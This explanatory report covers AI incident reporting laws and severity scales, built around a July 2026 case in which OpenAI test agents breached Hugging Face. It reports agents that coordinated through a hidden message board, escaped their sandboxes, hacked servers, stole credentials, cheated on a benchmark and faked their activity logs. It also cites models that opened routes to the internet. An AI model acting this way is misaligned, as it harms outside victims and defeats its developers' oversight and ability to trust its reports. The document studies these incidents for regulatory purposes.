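# Government Responses to AI Incidents: Incident Reporting and Enforcement Scaled to Severity

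## What an AI incident is and how governments learn of one

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an artificial intelligence (AI) system leads to harm. Examples include a car whose driving software fails to brake for a pedestrian and a language model that breaks into another company's computers. A government has to find out about the incident, often from the company whose product failed, and then decide what to do. Its options range from requesting information to ordering the system switched off.

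The laws that govern this work are new. The European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose AI models only on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). In the United States, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) finds these requirements too narrow.

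### Incidents, near misses and hazards

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a set of definitions in 2024 that it hoped governments would share. It defines an AI incident, in the text reproduced by the research blog beSpacific, as any "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four kinds of harm: harm to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. Because the definition includes "development", it also covers what happens inside a laboratory before the product is sold.

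OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* uses a separate term, "hazard", for danger that has not yet caused harm. In the wording given by the trade association techUK, a serious hazard is something that "could plausibly lead to" a serious incident or a disaster. A hazard can be a standing condition, such as a fault in a safety filter that nobody has yet exploited. A near miss is an event that is already over and could have caused harm but did not, such as a delivery robot stopping on a railway crossing when the train happens to be late.

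Not everyone draws these distinctions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, counts any "alleged harm or near harm event" that involves an AI system, so it includes near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that collections with different definitions capture different events and record different facts about them, which makes their counts hard to compare. Older safety regimes tend to define incidents broadly. According to *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), security-critical sectors define an incident by clear criteria and include near misses and early warning signs; the United States' transport accident investigator, for example, counts some malfunctions that harmed nobody. Most recent AI laws instead list narrower categories tied to harm.

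### Models, systems and the companies behind them

An AI model is the trained core of a product, a very large set of numbers that a computer has adjusted on training data until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. An AI system is the model and everything around it, including the instructions, the tools it can operate, the filters that block dangerous requests and the screen the user sees. One model can be part of thousands of systems. This is especially true of general-purpose models, which "can perform many different tasks", according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. When a hospital's chatbot gives dangerous advice, the fault may lie in the model, in how somebody built the chatbot around it, or in both.

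A developer trains a model, while a deployer puts an AI system to use, as a bank does when it screens loan applications with software it bought from another company. One company often does both. European law calls the developer a "provider", a term it also uses for companies that supply finished systems. Arnold and Llerena expect the developers of the most capable models to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of those models, and to run them with fewer safeguards than the public versions have.

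Governments can also step in at two different times. Some rules apply before release and require tests, documents or even permission. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT owner says AI acted on its own* (2026), the White House barred Anthropic in June 2026 from releasing its models to non-US citizens, later told OpenAI to pause the release of more powerful models, and has since lifted both restrictions. Other measures start only after something has gone wrong. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) discusses these as "post-deployment monitoring" and bases its approach on government systems that collect reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses. This division overlooks harm that begins before a product reaches the public, as happened in July 2026.

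### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a public library of AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, to judge which safeguards they needed. The models worked as agents, programs that carry out long series of actions on a computer with little supervision. They ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct access to the internet. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block high-risk cyber activity to measure the most the models could do.

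Two models took part in the attack. Most of the activity came from one that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls Internal Model 1, a research model comparable in scale to the company's commercial GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI (2026) first described it, on 21 July, as an "even more capable pre-release model", and added a week later that it was an internal prototype the company had never meant to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol itself, which was still unreleased during the tests. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI had shown that model's abilities to the US government and let a small group of partners try it first. It was released publicly on 9 July, a date that Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) had reported the day before.

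Starting in May, agents that should have been working separately left messages for one another in a shared internal service, and some of the agents reached the internet. A team at OpenAI saw signs of both in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity made the service fail. OpenAI opened a security incident the next day, but the people leading the response did not know about the agents' message board. They repaired the service, which happened to erase the board, and the tests resumed. By 8 July the agents had rebuilt the board and were on the internet again.

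The agents were looking for answers to ExploitGym, a test of 898 tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that got stuck began searching outside services for solutions, and Hugging Face seemed likely to have them. About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". OpenAI says the effort was unnecessary even for cheating, because most of the agents already had the answer the test asked for. They carried on because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring would require more.

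The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, as covered in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents copied some private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, and it advised its users to change their access tokens. The agents also entered four accounts on four other services. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator rights over a research cluster, though OpenAI says its customers' data stayed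 safe.

The breach injured nobody, and Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited, but it still fits the OECD's definition of an incident, most naturally as harm to property. The events of May and June are harder to classify, though agents with an unapproved channel and an unapproved route to the internet look like a clear example of a hazard. A duty to report hazards might have alerted a government six weeks before the break-in, but only if someone at OpenAI had understood what the late-May sightings meant.

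OpenAI was also slow to realise that its own agents were the attackers. A security alert on 19 July prompted the investigation that linked them to Hugging Face a day later. Two people told Reuters, which broke the story in *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), that the company realised its part only after Hugging Face had published its account on 16 July. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not name any. Within days, Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during testing, Fortune (2026) reported, and Meta made a similar admission.

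### How governments find out

News of an incident can reach a government through the company responsible, the victim, a journalist, an outside researcher or the government's own testing. In the Hugging Face case, the news came first from the victim. The company's monitoring caught the intrusion, and by the time OpenAI got in touch, on or around 20 July, Hugging Face had already called the FBI, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters. But a victim sees only what happened on its own systems. Hugging Face reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. It had to use a Chinese open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) because the safety filters on commercial models blocked the attack data. Afterwards, it knew that an AI agent had broken in but still could not tell which model had powered it. The owners of the other four accounts were in an even weaker position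 because they depended on OpenAI to notify them.

Only OpenAI could supply the missing information, and it did so voluntarily. It briefed the Trump administration before going public on 21 July, one anonymous source told The Philadelphia Inquirer. Two days later a White House official confirmed that Michael Kratsios, the president's top technology adviser, had been briefed, according to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026). Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page of the state's emergency services office, invites developers to report critical safety incidents in confidence, and the law behind it, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, provides for reports from the public too. But an official of that office told a hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report. Federal arrangements are weaker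 still. The White House's new framework for advanced models has no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that a model causes before its release, sources told Axios for its *Scoop* (2026).

The European Union also requires incident reporting, and another OpenAI case shows how this can work alongside press coverage. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to pass messages. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet; the company denied that any of its lawyers had done so. OpenAI has since filed an incident report with the European Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, but the Commission would not say when it received the report.

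In the Hugging Face case, reporters uncovered how long OpenAI had failed to notice the breach, though not the breach itself. Companies have little reason to volunteer that sort of fact. Such journalism depends on insiders who are willing to talk, and the EU has opened a confidential whistleblower tool to give them a direct way to report. Governments also gather press coverage in bulk. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an OECD monitor that draws on a service processing more than 150,000 news articles a day, but the monitor can find only what a newsroom has already published. Lawmakers in Washington had little more to go on. On 31 July, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing. Their letter, posted by the House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), cites only OpenAI's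 own posts and press articles in its footnotes.

OpenAI later asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and they published a 91-page analysis on 26 August (Fortune, 2026). Outside researchers had been more useful as a source of early warning. Some months before the breach, METR had reported that AI models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks.

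The UK government's AI Security Institute had given a similar warning when it found that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain complex cyber operations over long periods. Such tests show officials what a model might do, but not what it has just done on a company's own servers, and government testers may never see a prototype that stays inside the company. Arnold and Llerena therefore want the law to give governments visibility into models that companies use only internally.

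Nearly everything governments knew about the breach by the end of August came from an alert victim, a persistent press and a company that chose to publish. Another victim might have missed the intrusion, and another company might have kept silent. Any system for handling AI incidents therefore has to settle what a company must report and what the government should do once it knows.

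## Which incidents must be reported

A company has to report an AI incident only if a law contains a reporting trigger, the condition that makes reporting an event a legal duty. The OECD's definition imposes no such duty. It gives governments a common vocabulary, and it is broad enough to include a chatbot that infringes a copyright. Lawmakers who attach consequences to a definition have narrowed it in different ways. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, while California's officials concluded that the same breach fell below their state's threshold. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the Act covered this breach but may not cover a future one.

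### Four harms in the EU AI Act

The AI Act's term for a reportable event is "serious incident". Article 3(49) defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four harms:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of duties under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights";
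- serious harm to property or the environment.

This list resembles the OECD's but has a higher threshold. Disruption of infrastructure must be irreversible as well as serious, so a power cut that engineers repair within two days may not count. The list also leaves out harm to communities. Only harm to fundamental rights has no qualifier such as "serious".

The Act uses this definition in two reporting duties. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces product safety rules. High-risk systems are those the Act lists by use, such as biometric identification, and those that serve as safety components in regulated products. Article 55 requires providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's term for the most capable models, to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

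Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it probably binds nobody yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July and known as the Digital Omnibus, postpones the core rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. It does not mention Article 73, which is elsewhere in the Act. But the reporting duty depends on a system being legally high-risk, and no system is until the classification rule in Section 1 applies. The duty therefore takes effect in practice on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and on 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. This is an inference from how the articles fit together, since the amendments give Article 73 no new date.

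Many products will stay outside Article 73 even then. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Article 73 also does not apply directly to a list of products governed by sector-specific laws. The list already included cars and aircraft, and the Omnibus moved machinery onto it. The Commission must write an equivalent of Article 73 into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

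Providers also lack final guidance on Article 73. The European Commission opened a consultation on its draft in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025) but had not published the final version as of July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

### Stretching the definition to models

The duty for general-purpose models, set out in Article 55, has applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce it. Providers must record serious incidents and report what they know about them "without undue delay".

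Its weakness is that it borrows a definition of a serious incident that, as Bastians and Herbosch point out, nobody adapted for general-purpose models. The Act originally dealt only with AI systems built for a specific purpose. Lawmakers added the part on general-purpose models after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, but the definition still refers to systems. It lists four harms, and a computer break-in is not one of them. Harm to property is, but "property" appears to mean physical objects, at least where AI systems are concerned, so stolen data and compromised servers may not qualify however much they cost the victim.

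The Commission has tried to close this gap in two documents. Its guidelines on general-purpose models count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents. Examples include cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration of model parameters", in which someone, or the model itself, copies these numbers out of a secure environment. Companies can sign the second document, the Code of Practice, to show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has done so. The Code requires a report if a model's involvement led "directly or indirectly" to a serious cybersecurity breach.

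Neither document binds companies or courts. But only the Commission enforces these rules, and it has said that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A provider that relies on the text of Article 3(49) alone would therefore have to be ready to defend its reading before the EU's Court of Justice. Bastians and Herbosch expect the Commission's position to hold up well there, because the court consistently interprets provisions in light of their purpose and context as well as their wording. Article 55 is meant to keep the regulator informed about systemic risk, and a reading that excluded most cyberattacks would defeat that purpose.

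### Critical safety incidents in three American states

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and was the first American law of its kind. Its term is "critical safety incident". The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive of AI laws, recognises four categories:

- **Weights:** somebody gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), alters them or copies them out without authorisation, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
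- **Catastrophe:** "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
- **Loss of control:** "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".
- **Deception:** a frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and it must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk".

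A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to the "death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

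Summaries of SB 53 often blur these categories. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, for instance, describes a duty to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, which leaves out deception. The 50-person threshold does not apply to loss of control, where an injury to one person, such as a broken arm, is enough. SB 53 also defines property as "tangible or intangible property", so stolen data can count in California even if it does not under EU law, though the loss would have to exceed $1 billion.

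A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Any developer that has trained or started training such a model must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. Some of the law's other duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

Arnold and Llerena found that New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition as California's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's four categories almost word for word. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an emerging common model among the states. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, a few days before the break-in at Hugging Face. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster,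 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*), the same day as New York's reporting duty.

The states differ on how much a developer must know before the duty to report begins. In California, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, while in Illinois it starts when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has occurred. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) uses the same test as Illinois, but the period can also start when the developer itself determines that an incident has occurred. The difference could matter for a company that has the evidence in its logs but misreads it, as OpenAI did in late May. In California, the company could argue that it had not yet discovered the incident, but a regulator in New York or Illinois could respond that the facts the company already had would have convinced a reasonable developer.

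### Two federal bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas put forward in June, takes a much broader approach. The Secretary of Commerce would designate which models and developers it covers, using capability or other thresholds set by regulation rather than a fixed computing threshold. A covered developer would have to report when it "knows, or reasonably believes" that any of several events has occurred.

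Some reportable incidents are events or behaviour, including a model's attempts to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems. Theft of model weights also counts, as does attempted theft with a credible prospect of success. Other reports would be triggered by a model's capabilities. A developer would have to report that a model could materially help with attacks on important software or infrastructure, or with the development of weapons of mass destruction, at a level that poses serious risks to national security or public safety. Evidence that a model can automate AI research unprompted would count on similar terms. Developers would have to report these capabilities even if nothing had gone wrong, and a successful laboratory test could be enough to require a report.

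Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. The bill stays closer to the state laws, keeping the term "critical safety incident" and the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it drops most of the harm requirements. Unauthorised access to model weights, deception of the developer outside a test designed to provoke it, and loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. The bill would also override state rules on incident reporting, including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so its definition would replace theirs.

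Neither bill had become law by September, when Mission Local reported that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law. California's *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September, describes federal action as "not forthcoming".

### The Hugging Face breach under each law

In California, three of the four categories do not apply because the breach injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The fourth, deception, applies only if all of its several elements are present.

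The model has to be a frontier model. OpenAI has not published enough to show whether Internal Model 1, the prototype behind most of the attack, took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The model must also have used deceptive techniques against its own developer. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide anything, and noted that the agents might simply have used every available means to finish their task. The evidence has since grown stronger. Mission Local reported that the independent investigation in August found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is hard to call anything but deception.

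Arnold and Llerena think the law's exclusion for evaluations arguably does not cover OpenAI's test, and the wording supports them. The statute excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the behaviour in question is deception of the developer. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill. KQED, however, reports that the law "expressly excludes" this kind of test.

The remaining element, "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest. Arnold and Llerena argue that a breach with limited financial damage and no injuries is far from the mass casualties described in the statute, and that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes the possible consequences of its actions more serious. On the other hand, the statute's list of catastrophic conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of the developer's control, and the agents did both, though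 not on a catastrophic scale. The statute doesn't specify whether a small example of the listed conduct "demonstrates" a greater risk of a large one.

California's officials treated the question as settled. After the August hearing, a spokesperson for the Governor's Office of Emergency Services defended the outcome, telling Mission Local that the law does not aim to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company". State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. OpenAI opposed that bill. It has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

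The same analysis would apply in New York and Illinois because they use the same definition, but their reporting duties were not yet in force in July.

Under the EU's rules, whether OpenAI had to report the incident depends on which text one follows. Under the wording of Article 3(49), the only plausible harm is serious harm to property, so OpenAI had nothing to report if property means physical objects. On the Commission's reading, the question is whether this was a serious cybersecurity breach "related to the model". The models here were the attackers rather than the targets, but Bastians and Herbosch argue that the phrase can still apply, because the word "self-exfiltration" already implies that a model can be the culprit and the Code of Practice lists cyber offences among the systemic risks a provider must address. As evidence that the breach was serious, they cite the number of agents,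 the escape from isolation and the falsified transcripts, all of which concern the agents' conduct more than the damage to Hugging Face.

The Act also essentially covers only models that a company has placed on the EU market. Internal Model 1 was never meant for release, and GPT-5.6 Sol became public only two days before the break-in began, after the agents had started to escape. Bastians and Herbosch regard Sol as the more natural trigger for the reporting duty. Because the duty extends to indirect causes, Sol's part in the attack brought the incident under the Act, and a report that left out Internal Model 1 would have lacked the most relevant information. If Internal Model 1 had acted alone, the duty to report would have been much more doubtful. The Act also exempts models made "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus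 on AI*, 2026). A company could try to claim that exemption for an internal prototype, but hardly for a commercial product like Sol.

So the breach was probably reportable if the Commission's interpretation is right, but probably not under the text alone. OpenAI's decision to report it does not show that reporting was required, because OpenAI has not treated every case alike. In May its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to the package registry for the Ruby programming language, and some of them tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Bastians and Herbosch suspect that the legal uncertainty is at least part of the reason.

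Moran's bill would have given a clearer result, provided the Secretary of Commerce had designated the models. The agents obtained unauthorised access to outside systems and got around safeguards, both of which are reportable. The bill excludes behaviour that a developer elicits "solely through an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior", but OpenAI had not set out to make its agents escape. The duty to report would also have begun much earlier. The signs in late May that agents were using an unapproved message board and had reached the internet would arguably have triggered it, and the models' hacking ability alone might have too. On the most natural reading of the FRONTIER Act, an escape from a sandbox appears to be loss of control, although a clearer definition of "loss of control" would remove some doubt.

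### Four choices behind a trigger

The example shows where the laws part ways. The table compares them on the four choices that decide most cases.

| Law or bill | Is harm necessary? | Main question of judgement | What the duty attaches to | Unreleased models | Result for the breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, though the Commission adds serious cybersecurity breaches | How serious is "serious"? | The model | Doubtful if no marketed model took part | Disputed; OpenAI reported it |
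| SB 53, RAISE Act, SB 315 | Yes, except for deception | Does deception show a higher catastrophic risk? | The model, above 10²⁶ operations | Included | Below the threshold, according to California |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | No | Could a capability pose serious risks? | Models that the Secretary designates | Included | Reportable, if designated |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Not for three of its four triggers | What is loss of control? | Developers above 10²⁶ operations | Included | Probably reportable |

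A rule that requires reports only after harm occurs is easy to apply but gives the government little new information. Arnold and Llerena observe that a government does not need a report to learn of an event that killed dozens of people. Reports are most useful before harm occurs, when there is still time to act and outsiders may not know about the problem. SB 53's deception category is the only part of the three state laws that covers incidents at that stage.

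But to know whether it must report, a developer first has to make a difficult judgement about whether its model's behaviour shows an increased risk of catastrophe. That usually takes the sort of investigation a report should start, and a company that is honestly unsure can stay silent. Moran's bill avoids this problem for many events, such as break-ins, that happen on a particular day, but its capability triggers raise it again. A capability emerges gradually over weeks of testing, and two competent teams could disagree about when a model first became able to "materially enable" an attack. The bill leaves the Secretary of Commerce to reduce such ambiguity through regulation.

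Whether a reporting law applies based on the model or the developer may determine how long it stays useful. Developers keep getting more capability from the same amount of computing. The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, expects models trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations to overtake today's best "in the near future". SB 53 encourages companies to report incidents with such models but doesn't require it, even if the developer is the largest in the world. From January 2027, a state department must review the statute's definition of a frontier model every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

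California and the EU may each miss incidents involving internal models, for different reasons. SB 53 covers a frontier model at every stage, including development and storage, and its reporting form has a field for incidents connected with internal use, but the Hugging Face breach fell outside the law because the harm was too small. On the Commission's reading of the EU's AI Act, a breach of that size would be serious enough to report, but it is unclear whether the Act applies if the model never reached the market. To close that gap, Bastians and Herbosch suggest extending the duty to purely internal models that have a substantial foreseeable impact within the EU, for example because they acted there. They are unsure whether the present Act would support this.

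### A wider definition and the question of near misses

Newsom's order of 18 September gave state agencies until 16 November to recommend changes to California's law, including an updated definition that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The Institute for Law & AI responded with a detailed proposal, *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*. It would make four kinds of event reportable as soon as they occur, whether or not anyone suffers harm:

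- unauthorised access to unreleased model weights, or their alteration or removal;
- a model's circumvention of its developer's controls;
- an autonomous cyberattack by a model;
- damage to critical infrastructure or disruption of it.

When harm does occur, the proposal replaces the mass-casualty threshold with a much lower one. Developers would have to report a single death, a serious injury or substantial property damage if a model materially contributed to it in one of the catastrophic-risk areas or through automated AI research. A frontier developer's duty would cover all its general-purpose models, including those still in training. The state could add categories by regulation as the technology changes. Developers would also have to keep reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, so that they couldn't avoid reporting by not looking.

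Under this definition, the Hugging Face breach would clearly have qualified as an autonomous cyberattack, and the escapes in late May would have qualified as a circumvention of controls. An incident that KQED describes, in which another unreleased OpenAI model got out of its sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, would also have qualified. That incident had no victim, and SB 53 as it stands would probably not require a report.

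The institute also wants developers to report near misses, because a near miss can reveal the same fault as a disaster and differ from it only by luck. Suppose an agent steals a password for a hospital's network but can't get in because the hospital happened to replace its passwords that morning. The developer still learns what it would have learned from a break-in. If the definition of an incident required harm, the developer could keep that knowledge to itself.

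Proposals agree less on what counts as a near miss. Moran's bill limits it to cases where serious harm was reasonably likely and failed to happen "only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards, controls, or mitigations" of the developer, such as a third party's conduct or luck. The hospital case would qualify. An agent that broke through two of its developer's barriers and stopped at a third would not, because a safeguard worked. This spares the government reports of routine successes, but it also means the government wouldn't learn how close the agent came to causing harm. For the EU, Bastians and Herbosch would instead include a near miss if it indicates a material increase in the systemic risk a model poses. Their test could cover the agent stopped at the third barrier, but it requires the same kind of forecast that makes SB 53's deception category so hard to apply.

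The main objection to broad triggers is that they are vague. A developer needs to know in advance what the law requires, and an agency that receives reports of every oddity may overlook the one that matters. METR found that models frequently try to cheat on hard tests, and a strict reading of "near miss" could require developers to report much of that behavior. The institute would therefore separate two duties. The first covers listed categories of events that a developer can observe without predicting their consequences. The second covers any other incident, including a near miss, that the developer believes bears materially on public safety, public health or national security. The institute argues that this second duty creates no legal uncertainty because it depends on what the developer itself believes.

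The catch-all works better for companies that are unsure whether to report an incident than for those that would rather not. A reluctant company can decide that an incident was immaterial, and a regulator would have to prove that the company believed otherwise. The catch-all is therefore likely to work best with developers that would have volunteered the information anyway. Some of the listed events are also harder to observe than the institute suggests. An autonomous cyberattack on another company is easy to recognize, but "circumvention of its developer's controls" could mean either an escape from a sandbox or a user talking a chatbot into answering a forbidden question, which happens far too often for individual reports.

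Evaluations raise a similar problem. KQED describes a test in April in which a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then also built a route to the wider internet. The researcher had asked for the escape, so a duty to report it would penalise a company for testing its model. A government would want to hear about the internet route, which was not part of the test. The word "solely" in Moran's bill allows for this distinction, while the institute's list has no exception for tests.

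Regulators can fix these drafting faults with examples and exclusions once reports start to arrive. A threshold that is too high is harder to correct, because the agency never sees the incidents that would reveal the mistake. Arnold and Llerena add that the breadth of a trigger should depend on the burden it imposes. When a report consists of a date and a short description, as it does under all three state laws, a wide definition creates little work for developers. Lawmakers can keep narrow categories for cases in which they require much more.

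## Grading incidents by severity

A reporting trigger determines only whether an incident must be reported. A severity grade places the incident on a scale, so that officials can turn to the worst cases first. In the OECD's definitions, an AI incident becomes a serious incident and then a disaster as the harm grows, and a hazard can become a serious hazard. There is little agreement beyond such outlines. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* found no standard way to classify AI incidents, which makes it hard to compare urgent cases across companies or countries.

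### What goes into a grade

Most scales start with the size of the harm. This is fairly simple for road crashes. The KABCO scale, used in American traffic safety, runs from K for a death, through three grades of injury, to O for property damage alone. AI can cause many kinds of harm, so a general scale has to equate them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) sets a number of deaths for each of six levels, then works out matching amounts of other harms. Its lowest level starts at $10 million in damage or a diplomatic disagreement that leads to small trade sanctions. Its highest starts at $400 trillion in damage or a nuclear war between major powers. No measurement can show that these harms are equal, so a regulator who adopts such a scale also adopts the value judgments behind it.

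A severity scale can also measure the wrong thing. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) weighted self-driving incidents using severity ratings that analysts had assigned for national security purposes. These ratings seemed to reflect regulatory and social impact more than injuries, and the paper recommends a validated scale such as KABCO for future reporting.

An incident's severity depends on both how many people it affects and how badly it harms each of them. A leaked email address is a small harm, but a leak of 100 million addresses may deserve a higher grade than one broken leg.

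Two incidents that look equally bad on the first day can differ in whether their damage can be undone. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades the actions of AI agents from L0 to L6. An action that affects only the current user gets L2 if it can be undone and L3 if it can't. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) plots severity and persistence on separate axes, because people may still be able to contain a very harmful event. After the Hugging Face breach, the company could rebuild its servers, but nobody can be sure of recalling the private test data that became public.

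Spread is how far effects travel from where they began. A fault in one model can appear at once in thousands of products that use it, and is likely to recur until somebody corrects the model. A repair made outside the model may not last. For instance, OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board within days of losing it.

Harm that could have happened but did not is the hardest to grade. An older scale in the AI Incident Database gives potential and actual harm the same grade, so "severe" covers incidents in which a small number of people were, or almost were, gravely injured or killed. This keeps near misses from being overlooked, but a reader who sees only the grade can't tell whether anybody died. The OECD avoids the problem by grading hazards on a separate scale.

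An incident's severity grade can depend on what the scale measures. The Hugging Face breach ranks low by damage but near the top by what the agents did. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* assigns L4 to reaching another party's systems and L5 to gaining new privileges, such as a stolen access token. It assigns L6 to a chain of completed harmful actions that escalates from step to step.

### How other fields combine them

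The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) has seven levels, each representing roughly ten times the severity of the one below. Assessors separately rate the effects on people and the environment, the loss of barriers and control inside the plant, and the weakening of its safety systems. The event's overall rating is the highest of the three results. Chernobyl and Fukushima are at level 7, and Three Mile Island, where part of the core melted but little radiation escaped, is at level 5. Assessors also grade near misses, but a failure of safety systems alone can reach no higher than level 3, the rating given to a 1989 fire at the Vandellòs plant in Spain that released no radiation. The drawback of using the highest result is that an event with moderate harm in all three areas is rated no higher than an event with moderate harm in one.

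The World Health Organization (WHO) skips grading for a few diseases. Under its International Health Regulations, a country must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS or a new influenza that infects people. If countries waited until the number of cases made the severity obvious, it would be too late to contain the outbreak. For most other events, officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it risks spreading internationally, and whether it risks leading to travel or trade restrictions. They must report it if at least two answers are yes.

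Banks and other financial firms in the EU follow the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which sorts computer incidents into major and not major. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024) sets out the test. An incident is major if it affected critical services and met at least two of these six thresholds:

- it affected more than 10% of the clients using a service, or more than 100,000 clients, or passed similar limits for transactions and business partners;
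- it damaged the firm's reputation, for which coverage in the media is enough;
- it lasted more than 24 hours, or put a critical service out of action for more than two hours;
- it had an impact in at least two EU countries;
- it compromised data in a way that harms the firm's business or its ability to comply with the law;
- it cost, or will probably cost, more than €100,000.

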